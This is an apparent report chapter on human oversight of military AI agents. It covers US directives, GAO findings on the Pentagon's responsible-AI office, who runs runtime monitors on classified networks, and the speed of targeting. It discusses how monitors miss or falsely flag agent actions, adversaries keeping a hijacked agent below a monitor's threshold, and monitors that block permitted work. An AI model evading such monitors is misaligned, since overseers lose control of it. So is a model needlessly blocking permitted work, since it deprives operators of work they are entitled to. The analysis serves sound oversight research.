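The main American rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (January 2023 version), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the limits its operators intended, it must stop or request their input before continuing. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. The directive does not define "appropriate" in seconds or in decisions per person, and it sets no limit on a monitor's misses or false alarms.

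A newer version of the directive may be coming. *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and on 16 September *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still cited the 2023 version as the department's rule.

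The directive is about weapons, so much of it may not apply to software that only recommends targets. The department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, cover all its AI systems. They require the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO's 2021 strategy for AI has almost the same requirement. But being able to deactivate a system only helps if someone notices the misbehaviour in time, and neither document specifies how reliably that must happen.

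The June memorandum also calls for AI that is reliable, steerable and controllable. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents this as compatible with faster adoption. That is possible in principle, since officers will use a system more readily if they trust it, as the F-16 pilots did with Auto-GCAS. But Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum named no office to assure these qualities and directed no money to that work. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy had set up a board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not imposed by law.

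Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise such directives without Congress's approval. Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, therefore proposed writing Directive 3000.09 into law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted the amendment in June and sent the defence bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. If the amendment became law, a later secretary could not drop the rule on human judgment by memo. The amendment would probably do little for the duty officer, because that officer's agent searches databases and does not fire weapons.

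### A responsible AI office with seven vacancies

In October 2026 GAO published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of Responsible AI, the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The review explains that a division of the department's chief AI office was meant to build trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and also to remove policies that slow adoption. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

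According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's summary of GAO's review, officials thought the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies during a reorganisation. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished. The council that coordinates this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and it still has no charter that sets its duties or how often it should meet. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they had run into problems while the council was not meeting that coordination would have helped to solve. The department accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing.

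The division writes guidance and leaves the services and agencies to carry it out, so its vacancies do not mean that alarms are going unanswered. Even at full strength, it could not have reviewed the alarms itself. Ten people working eight hours a day, at two minutes per alarm, could review 2,400 alarms a day, while the monitor in the worked example raises about 10,000.

GAO also surveyed ten services and agencies about one AI project each, including target recognition and agents. In seven cases the respondents expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and in three they did not know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four said their offices had not identified the project's operational risks. The department had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the real total was probably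 higher, so ten cases can't represent them all. The survey ended in August 2025, before the strategy that sped up adoption. "Continuous monitoring" could also mean a monthly accuracy check, which would not help an officer who has two minutes to stop an agent.

In the survey, the Marine Corps reported that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available in its classified environment, where an agent with access to informants' names would work. The Air Force said that suppliers' models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics, so an investigator who wanted to know why an agent opened a database might need the supplier's help.

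### Who would investigate an alarm

The duty officer has minutes to decide whether to stop the agent. Afterwards, somebody has to find out why the alarm went off and whether other agents have the same fault, which takes days and requires access to the logs and knowledge of the model.

The amount of this work depends on how many actions the agents take, which is not public. If an agent takes 200 actions for each target, 5,000 targets a day would produce the million actions of the worked example. At the 0.4 percent false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured on programming work, the monitor would raise 4,000 false alarms a day. If a person spent two minutes on each, reviewing them would take about 17 people, not counting the work of investigating true alarms.

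Several offices that could help with the slower work have lost staff. The office that independently tests weapons would be well placed to check whether a monitor's alarms are useful. GAO found that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered it cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing later partly recovered. Hegseth expected the reorganisation to save $300 million a year and make the armed forces more efficient.

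Other staff try to prevent and investigate harm to civilians. *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*, from Sen. Mark Kelly's office, reports that Kelly told Cooper at a hearing that he understood Central Command's team for this work had shrunk from ten people to one. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports a watchdog's finding that a Pentagon-wide programme on civilian harm had also stopped holding meetings and lost staff before anyone formally decided its future. None of these staff were monitoring AI agents, but if an agent's mistake contributed to a bad strike, they would be among the people who had to trace the strike back to it.

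### Who runs the monitor on a classified network

A company that rents out a model over the internet can run the monitor itself, as OpenAI does for some customers. On a classified network, the company's ordinary staff cannot see the data, so either the company must install its monitor there and employ people with security clearances to look after it, or the department or another contractor must run one. The choice determines who sees the alarms, who can change the threshold and who learns from the false alarms.

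In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether a supplier may limit what the military does with its model. Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous targeting and spying on Americans. The department insisted on "all lawful purposes" and cut the company off from government contracts in March, according to the University of Georgia's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*. The department also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and on 13 October Anthropic asked a federal appeals court to rehear its challenge to the label. On 1 May, the department had raised the number of companies with advanced models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

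There is a good case for the department's position. Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and a company's executives answer to neither voters nor the chain of command. A supplier is also poorly placed to judge individual actions. It can't know that the commander approved the informant query aloud, and it faces none of the danger if its software refuses the query while a launcher is aiming at an outpost.

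There is a good case for Anthropic's position too. The developer often knows a model's weaknesses better than the customer does, and a model can be unreliable even when its use is lawful. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models made up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions, though models have improved a great deal since. The Federation of American Scientists also considers the phrase "all lawful purposes" nebulous. If the law on a new kind of surveillance is unsettled, the phrase leaves the customer to decide whether its own use is lawful.

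The two sides were arguing mostly about the contract's limits on the customer. A runtime monitor cannot settle that argument because it checks only the agent's behaviour. If an officer orders an agent to search Americans' private messages and the agent obeys, it has followed its instructions. That is not misbehaviour by the definition used here, so the monitor should not raise an alarm.

The rules that followed the dispute could still affect monitors. The June memorandum bars suppliers from disabling deployed models without approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* says the terms also cover degrading or materially modifying a system. It is unclear how these terms would apply to a supplier's monitor that blocks an agent's actions,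 or to an update that makes the monitor stricter. The department could avoid the problem by approving certain blocks in advance. Otherwise, a supplier that discovers a new kind of misbehaviour may need permission before its monitor can stop it.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* explains that agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. The provision seems to be aimed at disputes like Anthropic's. But to the customer, a monitor that often blocks permitted work also limits use, so a supplier worried about losing its contract has a reason to raise the alarm threshold and accept more misses. A higher threshold would be right for some combat tasks, but the supplier would be choosing it to protect the contract, without knowing how much harm a miss would do.

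If the department ran the monitor itself, it would control the threshold and have access to its own orders, which the monitor needs to recognise permitted actions. But it would know less than the supplier about how the model tends to fail, and with eight suppliers it would have eight sets of failures to learn. Kane and Chaudhry write that the department has not expanded its evaluation staff, legal capacity or infrastructure to match. A shared arrangement seems better in principle: the company would supply the detector, and the department would supply the orders and set the threshold. Agent Network's announcement names its contractors but does not specify who will do any of these tasks.

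### The argument over speed

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The witnesses came from human rights groups and research institutes, according to the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian AI governance researcher, testified that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Oliverio reports that she doubted that a person supervising several AI systems can recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene in time. She said that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. The person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge the system.

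This argument was based on experience and included no measurements, but other evidence supports parts of it. The Patriot crews had all three of those problems, and testers reviewing a coding agent's requests caught fewer dangerous ones late in a session. Nobody has shown publicly how often officers who use Maven approve a wrong recommendation.

The military's main reason for speed is that the side that decides first has the advantage. Officers describe combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and ABC 17 News quotes Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, as saying that AI is speeding it up exponentially. Hegseth told senators in the spring that the United States "absolutely" had to stay ahead, and named targeting among the uses, according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). Task & Purpose reports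 that the retired general Joseph Votel favours AI in target selection because it can search far more data than people can. The extra data could also protect civilians, for example by showing that a building is a school. Delay can also lead to deaths on one's own side when an enemy launcher is about to fire again.

Critics and officers are partly talking about different stages. AI saves time mostly in finding, sorting and comparing information, and a command could use a little of that time for checking. If preparing a target used to take three hours and now takes five minutes, adding ten minutes of independent checking would still leave the process 12 times as fast as before.

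Those ten minutes could be too long when the target is a mobile launcher, but a building cannot move. In the case of the school in Iran, a short delay would have had little downside, but it would have helped only if the person checking had looked at something other than the outdated record, such as a recent photograph. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, whom O'Shaughnessy and Oyer quote, blamed both the people who had failed to update a database and those who had built a system fast enough to make that failure deadly.

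A command could therefore vary the time for checking by type of target. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula distinguishes AI that supports the chain of decisions leading to a strike from AI that controls that chain. The distinction is useful but hard to apply at high speed, because an officer who has seconds to accept or reject a list of targets may be leaving most of the decision to the software.

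### Figures that are not public

The department has not published how many alarms its monitors raise on AI systems, how often officers override those alarms, or how often acceptable actions trigger them. There is also no public miss rate. The public figures, such as 1,000 targets in a day or options within seconds, measure output and can't be used to calculate error rates.

The department may keep such counts in secret, but there is reason to doubt that its records are complete. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. If a strike's records do not show whether AI played any part, nobody can reconstruct which alarms an officer saw beforehand. NORAD had a similar gap in its records before June 1980.

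After the strike on the school, Democrats in Congress led by Representative Sara Jacobs wrote to Hegseth to ask whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified the information, Common Dreams reported. Kelly later asked Cooper about the strike, and Cooper said it was still under investigation.

Some secrecy is justified. An enemy who knew a monitor's threshold could try to keep a hijacked agent just below it, and one who knew its false-alarm rate could try to flood the officers with alarms. But the department could give totals to the congressional committees that already handle classified material, or to GAO, without publishing them.

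An auditor could not judge a monitor by its alarm count alone, because fifty alarms a day could mean that the agent behaves well or that the monitor misses nearly everything. The auditor would also need the number of actions the monitor watched, the results of checks on a random sample of unflagged actions, and the share of planted misbehaviour that the monitor caught. GAO could start with the seven projects whose staff expected continuous monitoring, and ask each for last month's alarms and the name of the office that received them.
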